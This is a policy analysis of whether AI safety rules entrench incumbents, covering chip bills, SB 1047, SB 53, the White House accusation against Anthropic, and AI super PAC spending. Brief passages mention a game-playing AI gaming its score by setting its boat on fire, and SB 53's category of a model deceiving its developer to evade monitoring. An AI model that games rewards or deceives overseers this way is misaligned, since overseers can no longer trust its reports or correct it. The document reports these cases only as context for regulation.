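Nvidia's influence did not last. By July 2026 the three newer bills were on their way into the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that the bills became more likely to pass in November, after news that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information.

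In the same testimony, to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang backed down on smuggling. He had once said there was "no evidence" that anyone was diverting chips, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes. He now told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His statement doesn't confirm the story about lobsters, but Anthropic was right that chips were being smuggled.

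On the day of the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to attach the three bills to the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three bills will probably become law, but they had not by 4 December. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

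Nvidia could even gain from the tracking bill it once resisted. It announced on 30 November that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. If Commerce adopts a standard that closely resembles that software, smaller chipmakers will have to pay to match what Nvidia has already built. A former congressional staffer described the same pattern to Wei and colleagues. There is no sign that Nvidia planned this, and the bill's other methods, such as inspections, might spare smaller chipmakers the expense. Nvidia's possible advantage is still a better candidate for entry-barrier capture than the protection that location checks supposedly give Anthropic.

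### Does reporting lead to permission?

A critic can concede that reporting excludes nobody today and still oppose it because it would make licensing easier to introduce later. Licensing an industry is difficult when the government doesn't know who is in it. A reporting rule gives the government a list of developers, a threshold that separates them from everybody else, and officials who understand what they do. After the next frightening incident, Congress would only need to add a requirement that developers get those officials' approval before proceeding.

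Parts of Biden's scheme fit this worry well. Companies had to report planned training runs up to six months ahead, when a licensing authority would want to hear about them. The proposed rule let officials ask about topics beyond those listed. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which would have received the reports, also grants and refuses export licences.

The bureau moved from requiring reports to requiring permission once, in the diffusion rule of January 2025. The rule required licences to export the weights of certain advanced models, with the same threshold as the reporting rule, 10^26 operations. It did not require a licence to train a model or sell access to it at home. It also exempted open-weight models, so the burden fell on the closed incumbents and not on the developers a16z had set out to defend. The Trump administration scrapped the rule before companies had to comply.

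Even so, showing that reporting would be useful to a licensing agency is not enough. Tax records would be useful to a government that wanted to confiscate savings. What matters is how much reporting changes the odds. If p₁ is the probability of a later licensing regime with reporting in place, p₀ the probability without it, and H the harm such a regime would do, then the argument adds

(p₁ − p₀) × H

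to the cost of reporting. Suppose, with invented figures, that p₁ is 30% and p₀ is 25%. A critic may then charge reporting with a twentieth of the harm of licensing, and not with all of it. The difference could even be negative, because officials who can see what developers are doing may feel less need to control them, as the NTIA's inquiry into open weights suggests.

Later events in the United States suggest that the difference is small. Trump removed the federal reporting duty in a day, and its absence did not prevent the June 2026 argument over government power to block model releases. A serious incident can probably lead to demands that companies get permission first, whether or not they have been filing reports.

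Several kinds of evidence would strengthen the critics' case. The most direct would be drafts or emails in which the people who wrote a reporting rule describe it as a first step towards licensing. The case would also be stronger if companies that supported reporting later lobbied to turn it into an approval requirement, particularly one that they could meet and their rivals could not, or if officials used a report to press a company to delay a training run when they had no legal power to require it. Evidence that countries with reporting rules went on to adopt licensing more often than similar countries without them would help as well. For chips, the critics would have a stronger case if Commerce stopped using location records only to find smuggled hardware and began to make a chip's continued operation depend on them.

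## California's SB 1047 and the companies that opposed it

Biden's reporting rule would have cost the leading AI companies so little that their attitude to it is very weak evidence about regulatory capture. California's Senate Bill 1047 is a better test because it would have cost them more. If safety rules serve incumbents, these companies should have supported it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The legislature passed it in late August over the written opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

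### What the bill required, and of whom

Arguments about SB 1047 are often confused because the two sides have different drafts in mind. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March version, which covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any other model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks. Before training, a developer had to certify under penalty of perjury that it could rule out hazardous capabilities. A developer that couldn't do so had to add safeguards, and could not train the model while an unreasonable risk remained.

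The benchmark clause, like the capability threshold that Altman preferred, would have come to cover start-ups as algorithms improved. By June the clause had been removed, and the bill covered a model only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) stresses that no official could change that figure. If the price of compute fell by a third, a $100 million training run would cost $67 million, and the bill would no longer cover it. The committee accepted that legislators might one day have to lower the figure to keep covering dangerous models.

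The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), differs from the earlier drafts on nearly every point that critics raised.

| | Earlier drafts, March to June | Final bill, August |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute |
| Fine-tuned models (existing models given further training) | A new model if fine-tuning took over 25% of the original compute | A new covered model at 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
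| Before training | Certify safety under penalty of perjury, or add safeguards | Secure the model, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down |
| Shutdown | Disputed wording that might have reached released copies | Only models and copies that the developer controls |
| Audits | Optional accreditation for auditors | An independent audit every year from 2026 |
| Prices | Uniform public prices for model access and computing clusters | No rule |
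| CalCompute, a public computing cluster | The state commissions one | A plan for one, if legislators fund it |

The final bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million of damage. They had to publish a redacted safety plan and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and they could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The state's attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a later violation, in addition to any damages.

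The Assembly committee denied that SB 1047 created a licensing regime. That is fair for the final text, which required no one to approve a model in advance, although a court could block one at the attorney general's request. It is less fair for the committee's own June amendments, which from 2028 would have required a certificate from an accredited auditor before release, so a private auditor could have refused permission. The final bill kept the audit but dropped the certificate, leaving a set of monitoring measures combined with a legal duty of care.

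### Liability for other people's changes

Developers of open-weight models feared the duty of care most, because they cannot control a model after releasing it. The bill also made the original developer responsible for modified copies, unless someone fine-tuned a copy extensively enough to make it a new model with a new responsible developer.

The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of those copies. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's guidance that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. By those figures, someone else could start to change the model's behaviour with about one 65-millionth of the original data, and the company that released it would still be responsible.

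Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that build or distribute open software and models, compared the developer's position to that of a word processor's maker, who can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. Anthropic (2024) had already tried to answer this kind of comparison in a letter of 23 July, arguing that a developer can train an AI system to refuse, whereas a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using a laptop. This argument is much stronger for closed models than for open ones, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. A company that sells access through its own servers can also watch for misuse and cut off the user. The same legal duty would therefore have been harder for an open developer to meet, even though the final bill required reasonable care rather than a guarantee.

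The final wording may also have accidentally spared open developers liability for modified copies of their models. Its definition of a modified copy covered fine-tuning below the threshold for a new model only if it cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes the cheap changes people were worried about. It looks like a drafting error, and a court might still have found that releasing the original model "materially enabled" the harm.

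Start-ups had a stake in this even though few would ever train a covered model. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that many start-ups build on open-weight models because they can't afford to train their own, and that they would suffer if Meta stopped releasing its best ones. The AI Alliance, a pro-open group that Meta and IBM helped to found, warned that the bill would increase reliance on proprietary systems. The bill could therefore entrench the companies that sell those systems even if it placed no legal duties on start-ups. But the danger was not immediate, because Meta's largest open model that summer was well below the bill's compute threshold. It had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which implies 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38% of the threshold.

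### Who opposed it and who supported it

OpenAI (2024) declared its opposition on 21 August, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models because weapons and competition with China are national matters. This appears consistent with Altman's request for a federal licensing agency, but none of the three bills in Congress that the letter endorsed would have put a binding safety duty on OpenAI. They would have supported a federal AI safety institute, research computing and AI education. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is a little harsh, since the letter objects to state officials enforcing rules about weapons, though it proposes no amendment. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, also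 criticised the company's stance in a letter that DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) covers, noting that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and now opposed an actual bill.

Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Meta's objection was closer to its business. Its deputy privacy chief, Rob Sherman, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" in a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Sherman also thought liability could narrow the market to a handful of models, according to Politico's newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). One of the largest companies in the world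 was therefore arguing, on behalf of small ones, that the bill would entrench large companies. Meta's interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and Meta would have been one of the few companies able to test it.

Trade associations made the same claim. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes the Chamber of Progress, whose corporate partners included Google and Amazon, saying that the bill would "entrench the largest incumbent players". The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom for a veto partly because it said the bill would impose liability "regardless of culpability", which is hard to reconcile with the bill's reasonable-care standard.

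Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the fullest case that the bill would hurt start-ups. In a letter of 2 August, before the last amendments, the firm wrote that large companies had large legal teams while start-ups would need expensive outside counsel, "handicapping entrepreneurs and open source projects to the benefit of big tech". The firm was right that the shutdown rule, as then worded, was not limited to models the developer controlled, and that officers would have to swear to guesses about future risks under penalty of perjury. Legislators later limited the shutdown rule to models the developer controlled and removed the perjury clause.

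The firm's evidence about who would have to comply was much weaker. It said early-stage start-ups routinely exceeded the $100 million threshold and cited the large sums they had raised, but the bill counted only the cost of the compute used to train one model. The firm also said anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law, but the bill placed the developer's duties on whoever trained the model or fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That much fine-tuning would have cost around $30 million, at $100 million for 10^26 operations. The firm listed three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations to show how fast coverage would grow, but these had been trained from scratch, so the threshold that applied to them was 10^26.

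Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter that more than 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The signatories said the bill could "undermine competition", as Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reports. The number of signatories is decent evidence that founders feared the bill, but it doesn't show that the bill covered their companies.

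Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, told Bloomberg Law she worried that SB 1047 "might protect the Big Tech" (*AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*). Her institute received some funding from Google, and she had recently co-founded an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Hugging Face was less hostile to the bill. Its researcher Yacine Jernite told Fortune (2024) that making developers more accountable was in line with the company's past positions, though he faulted the drafting. The company also praised CalCompute in a joint letter with Mozilla and EleutherAI.

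Elon Musk was the exception among the heads of large AI companies. In late August he said the decision was a tough call but California should probably pass the bill, although his company xAI was building models likely to be covered. Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter, so his support was consistent with his stated fears. The bill would also have burdened OpenAI, which he was suing.

Three groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. They answered the entrenchment claim by pointing to the $100 million condition, and the Action Fund argued that CalCompute would help level the playing field for academics and start-ups. The first answer is strong, but the second had weakened by August, when CalCompute was still unfunded. A coalition of opponents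 made that point to Newsom in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*.

Dan Hendrycks, who led the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, also had a possible financial interest in it. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI systems and might have gained customers under the bill. After critics raised this in July, he said he would give up his stake. A testing company's interest in mandatory audits is a reason to watch for evaluator capture, but it would not have protected OpenAI from competitors.

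### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's two letters are the most useful evidence because they list changes to the bill's text. In July the company said it did not support the bill as it stood. It wanted legislators to abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division, stop the state from suing over the quality of a safety plan before any harm had occurred, and make a poor plan count against a company after a catastrophe. It also asked them to delete the perjury clause, the pricing rule and the identity checks on cloud customers. Finally, it wanted a fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater.

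By 21 August, Anthropic (2024) had told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It judged the amended bill to be about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. Legislators had removed the division, the perjury clause and the pricing rule, and had narrowed the state's power to sue before harm occurred. They kept the identity checks, broad whistleblower protections and the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days.

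Most of these requests would not have helped Anthropic shut out rivals. It asked legislators to abolish the agency best placed to obstruct newcomers, and to let officials raise the threshold for covered models, which would have narrowed the bill further. Two other requests might have helped it. For a model that cost $100 million, Anthropic's fine-tuning threshold would have been $10 million, well below the roughly $30 million that the existing rule implied, so more companies adapting other developers' models might have had to comply. Anthropic also wanted to delete a pricing rule that would have stopped developers and cloud companies from discriminating unlawfully between customers, and might have protected start-ups. It correctly called the rule unrelated to catastrophic risk, but the company, which sells model access and had Amazon and Google as investors, gained from the rule's removal.

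On the whole, the requests look more like an attempt to soften the rules than to raise a barrier to entry, so weak-rule capture is the likelier charge. Anthropic defended them by arguing that nobody yet knew the best safety practices and that officials might require the wrong ones. The argument has merit in such a new field, but Yew and Judge would also expect a company to make it.

What Anthropic liked about the bill makes a better case for entry-barrier capture. Anthropic already had a safety plan of the kind the bill required, so complying would have cost it little. Under the final text, courts would also have considered whether a developer's plan was worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. An elaborate plan at Anthropic could then have become the standard for everyone else. A former congressional staffer described a similar method of raising rivals' costs to Wei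 and colleagues. But the rivals here were other companies spending over $100 million on a single model. Google and OpenAI had similar plans, and Meta, which did not publish one until February 2025, was far richer than Anthropic.

### The veto

Newsom (2024) gave reasons for vetoing the bill that hardly overlap with the start-ups' complaint. He wrote that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

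Meeting the first objection would have meant covering smaller developers, which Andreessen Horowitz feared most. But Newsom also mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation, and earlier that month he had publicly worried about a chilling effect on open source, so the critics' arguments had reached him. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reports that eight of California's Democrats in Congress had also urged a veto. It is therefore hard to tell how much the companies contributed to the decision. After the veto, Newsom convened experts whose work helped lead to SB 53, a narrower disclosure law enacted in 2025.

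### What the companies' opposition proves

The prediction failed for three of the four leading developers, and the fourth gave the bill a qualified welcome only after legislators had weakened it. This counts heavily against a joint plan to raise barriers. Suppose a company that secretly wanted the bill would oppose it in writing one time in five, and a company that disliked it would do so four times in five. Each letter of opposition would then cut the odds that the companies secretly wanted the bill to a quarter of what they were, and three independent letters would cut them to 1/64. But OpenAI, Google and Meta read the same analyses and belonged to overlapping trade groups, so their letters are weaker evidence than three independent ones.

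The three companies could have been bargaining for changes, as companies often do when they denounce a bill. Anthropic plainly was, but OpenAI wrote a week before the final votes and asked for no changes, so it appears to have been trying to stop the bill.

Their opposition to SB 1047 is much weaker evidence of whether they would have welcomed other rules. An incumbent could sensibly want licences, which protect the companies that hold them, and still fight liability, which falls hardest on the companies with the most to lose. A start-up facing a billion-dollar judgment can only go bankrupt, while Google would have to pay. Altman's 2023 proposal therefore has to be judged on its own evidence. OpenAI's conduct also fits a simpler pattern, in which a company endorses regulation in general and finds a reason to reject each bill that would bind it. That pattern leads to weak rules, and in California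 it ended with no rule that year.

The companies' opposition also doesn't show that the bill would have left the market open, because a rule can entrench companies that never wanted it. If compliance had cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, that would have been 5% of the compute bill for the cheapest covered model. The paperwork under Biden's reporting rule came to less than 0.1%. The 5% would have burdened a challenger just over the bill's threshold, but probably not enough to make it abandon a project of that size. The loss of open-weight models was a more serious risk to competition, and it depended on how courts would have interpreted "reasonable care" and how Meta's lawyers would have reacted. Even if Meta had stopped releasing open weights, start-ups would have had alternatives such as DeepSeek's V3, which came out three months after the veto and was trained with far less compute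 than the bill's threshold.

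## California's SB 53 and the White House accusation against Anthropic

On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but omits SB 1047's duty of care. Two weeks later David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill, so this time an incumbent had clearly backed the rule that critics said would protect it.

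### What the law requires

SB 53 covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model, including any further training they do. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The framework must also cover the risks of using the company's own models internally. The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety that the framework must meet. The attorney general can sue a company for violating its own framework, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less in it. A company that materially changes its framework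 must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Deception by a model to evade its developer's monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

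The whistleblower rules prohibit developers from punishing or silencing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. They protect only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so other employees must rely on older state law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and about 75 minutes of revenue at the $7 billion annual rate Anthropic reported in October 2025.

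SB 53 is close to what Anthropic had wanted from SB 1047, down to the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. A California Assembly analysis describes an earlier version of SB 53 that would have required audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. This history only partly supports a charge of weak-rule capture, because Newsom had already vetoed a stronger bill, and the California Legislature lists three advocacy groups and no AI company as SB 53's sponsors. Two of those groups had also sponsored SB 1047.

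New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. State Assembly member Alex Bores was one of its two main authors, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* had already noted that both bills were limited to large frontier developers. New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in June 2025 had penalties ten times as high and would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

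### What a start-up owes

A start-up's duties under SB 53 depend first on how much compute it uses and only then on its revenue.

| Duty under SB 53 | 10^26 operations or fewer, any revenue | Over 10^26, revenue up to $500 million | Over 10^26, revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a short report with each new model | No | Yes | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | No | Yes | Yes |
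| Protect whistleblowers | No | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous channel |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| Civil penalty in the law | None | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Nearly every start-up belongs in the first column. A start-up that fine-tunes another company's frontier model appears to belong there too, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute the developer itself has used. SB 1047, by contrast, would have covered anyone who spent enough on fine-tuning.

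The middle column covers companies with rich investors and few customers. Their short report has seven items: the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any restrictions on its use. A good product page already contains most of this. These companies also must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that skipped its report would break the law without facing the $1 million penalty, though an employee could still sue it for retaliation.

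When such a company's revenue passes $500 million, it has until the next calendar year to prepare. It must then have a framework, summarise its risk assessments, report regularly to the state and maintain an internal complaints channel. The affiliate rule stops a large company from avoiding these duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary, but it also ends a start-up's lighter treatment if a large company takes control of it.

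### The exchange of October 2025

On 13 October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared the public to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, he said, but people who look closely at modern AI find "a real and mysterious creature". He said that Anthropic's newest model sometimes seemed to act as though it was aware of being a tool, and he recalled a 2016 experiment in which an AI playing a boat-racing game kept setting its boat on fire because that scored more points than finishing the race.

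His policy request was much milder than his imagery. He wanted companies to listen to labour groups, religious leaders and other members of the public, and he wanted the public to make companies disclose information about the issues that worried people. He told people anxious about misaligned AI, "Force us to publish details on this." He did not ask for licences, but he said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things" and that a transparency regime should exist before the crisis comes.

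Sacks answered on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy and called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, complained that an "AI safety industrial complex" was using California to make law for the whole country.

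Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. He said the company had backed SB 53 only because Congress was moving slowly, and he compared the law to labels on food and medicine. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry by making it less likely that an accident would lead to a harsh reaction, such as the regulation of nuclear power.

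About a week later the investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, notes that Hoffman disclosed that his venture firm, Greylock, had invested in the company. He was hardly neutral, though he also praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, so he was not simply promoting one investment. Sacks replied that Hoffman funded "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, which had no bearing on SB 53. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks's reply. Sacks had an interest too, since he had co-founded a venture firm that invests in start-ups.

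Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He listed the company's government contracts and its points of agreement with Trump before addressing the charge. He wrote that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. By December he was in Washington meeting Trump officials and senators of both parties. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) described the trip as an attempt to repair relations.

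Amodei's customer argument is only partly convincing. Start-ups that build apps on Claude pay Anthropic, but a company could welcome those customers and still want no start-ups training rival models. The exemption is better evidence because it covers both kinds of start-up. Amodei still overstated the exemption when he wrote that the law applied only to the very largest companies, since companies in the table's middle column have light duties.

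### Was SB 53 harming start-ups?

SB 53 could not have done much harm by October 2025, because it did not take effect until January 2026. A law can do harm before it takes effect if investors avoid the companies it will cover, but Sacks offered no example of a start-up that had lost funding or moved away.

Neither he nor Amodei estimated what compliance would cost. If a large developer needed ten extra employees at $300,000 each, both invented figures, it would spend $3 million a year. That is 0.6% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold and 0.04% for one earning $7 billion. The burden is relatively heavier for the smaller company, but 0.6% is unlikely to stop a company that can afford to train frontier models. Entrants below the threshold would mostly have to publish a web page and file an occasional incident report. The law therefore barely changes how likely competitors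 are to enter the market, and Anthropic gains almost nothing from deterring them.

Krishnan's objection has more force, because a company may face many state laws at once. If the first state's law costs c, and each further state requires a share s of that work to be done again, complying in n states costs

c × [1 + (n − 1) × s].

With c at $3 million and 20 states, the total is $8.7 million if a tenth of the work is new in each additional state and $60 million if all of it is. The total depends on how closely states copy one another. New York's changes kept s low, since a company can meet both states' deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours. SB 53 also bars California cities and counties from adding rules on catastrophic risk, and lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports in place of its own.

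For an exempt start-up, c is close to zero, so twenty state laws identical to SB 53 would still cost it very little. Its risk is that one of the twenty states sets a much lower threshold. A developer can't easily keep an online model out of a single state, so the lowest threshold would in practice apply nationally.

Start-ups have better reason to complain about laws that regulate uses of AI. Colorado's 2024 law on systems that help make decisions about hiring, lending and similar matters can apply to a small software company that has never trained a large model. But Colorado passed it more than a year before SB 53, and it has nothing to do with frontier safety. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, many of them about fake images, chatbots or the government's own use of AI. Anthropic's support for one Californian bill does not make it principally responsible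 for all this legislation. Sacks's complaint about the number of state laws is plausible, but he tied it to an accusation about a law that spares nearly all start-ups.

### The campaign to override the states

The dispute over SB 53 was part of a larger one about pre-emption, in which a federal law or order stops states from applying their own rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Amodei opposed it in *The New York Times* in June, and on 1 July the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1. In his October statement, Amodei said he had opposed the moratorium because it would have blocked state action "without offering a federal alternative".

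Anthropic was open to federal pre-emption. Amodei wrote that he preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws, and in his June article he accepted that a federal transparency standard could replace them. He and Sacks both wanted one national rule but disagreed about how much it should require and whether the states should have to wait for it.

The Brennan Center (2025) noted that the moratorium's supporters planned another attempt. They failed to get pre-emption into that year's defence bill, and on 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. It also threatened some states' broadband funding and called for a legislative proposal for Congress. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB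 53 took effect three weeks later. The White House sent Congress its recommendations in March 2026. In July AI companies were still spending heavily to influence bills that Congress was developing, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

The effect of overriding state laws on start-ups and incumbents would depend on the law. If Congress cancelled Colorado's rules, small software companies would save money. If it cancelled SB 53, nearly all the savings would go to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, including Anthropic. A moratorium that puts nothing in SB 53's place could therefore be weak-rule capture, even if its supporters speak for start-ups. A federal standard could be too, if companies persuaded Congress to make it weaker than the state laws it replaced.

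### Who paid for what

Both sides put money into the 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with a promised $100 million and a position close to Sacks's. It wants a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules.

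Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on federal filings, reports that the network had taken in $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on races as of early December 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million, so four people supplied more than 90% of the total.

The network itself gave a much higher figure in April, when it announced that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). One affiliate, the nonprofit Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors. The filings can also obscure where the money went. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog alleges breaks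 disclosure rules.

Meta funds its own groups, which concentrate on state elections. It put $65 million into two of them, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026), and gave the familiar reason of a "patchwork" of inconsistent rules. TechBriefly's *Meta launches super PAC to back pro-AI candidates* (2025) reports that Meta had also lobbied against SB 53. Electronic filings collected by ProPublica show $46 million in contributions from Meta over two years. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* counted only $1.9 million in spending on races by late June, with the two largest committees dormant.

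Public First, the network that favours stronger safeguards, formed to oppose Leading the Future. By 1 December, its Democratic arm had spent $18.5 million on races (Transformer, *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, 2026) and its Republican arm had spent $7.9 million (Transformer, *Defending Our Values PAC*, 2026). Excluding transfers between its committees, the network had raised about $30 million by the end of September. About four-fifths came from its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors either.

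| Network | Main known backers | Raised, from filings | Spent on races | Position on state rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | $80.8 million | $37.6 million by early December 2026 | Override them with a federal framework |
| Meta's groups | Meta | $46 million in gifts from Meta | $1.9 million by late June 2026 | Elect state lawmakers friendly to the industry |
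| Public First | Public First Action, Anthropic staff | About $30 million by the end of September 2026 | $26.4 million by 1 December 2026 | Oppose federal efforts to quash them |

Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million in two instalments, in February and July 2026. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* later revealed that the company had barred the use of the first gift in federal elections, although Reuters had reported when it was announced that the money would back candidates. Anthropic now says that neither gift may influence any federal, state or local race. The restriction matters less than it appears to, because every dollar Anthropic gives for public education can free another donor's dollar for elections. Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, of which $20 million came from Anthropic and more than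 $60 million from other donors.

Anthropic's employees face no such restriction on their own money. Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, and five colleagues brought the total from Anthropic staff to about $3.2 million, according to Transformer's *Public First* (2026).

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's author, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York and lost in June. Leading the Future, the industry's network, spent $8.2 million against him. Public First, which wants more regulation, spent $13.2 million for him, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, or about 60% more than Leading the Future.

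Leading the Future then became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and attributed this to public anger about data centres and jobs. The network spent $5.2 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent supporting any other candidate. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported her defeat. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Democrats did well generally that year, and a candidate's defeat doesn't show what voters thought of SB 53.

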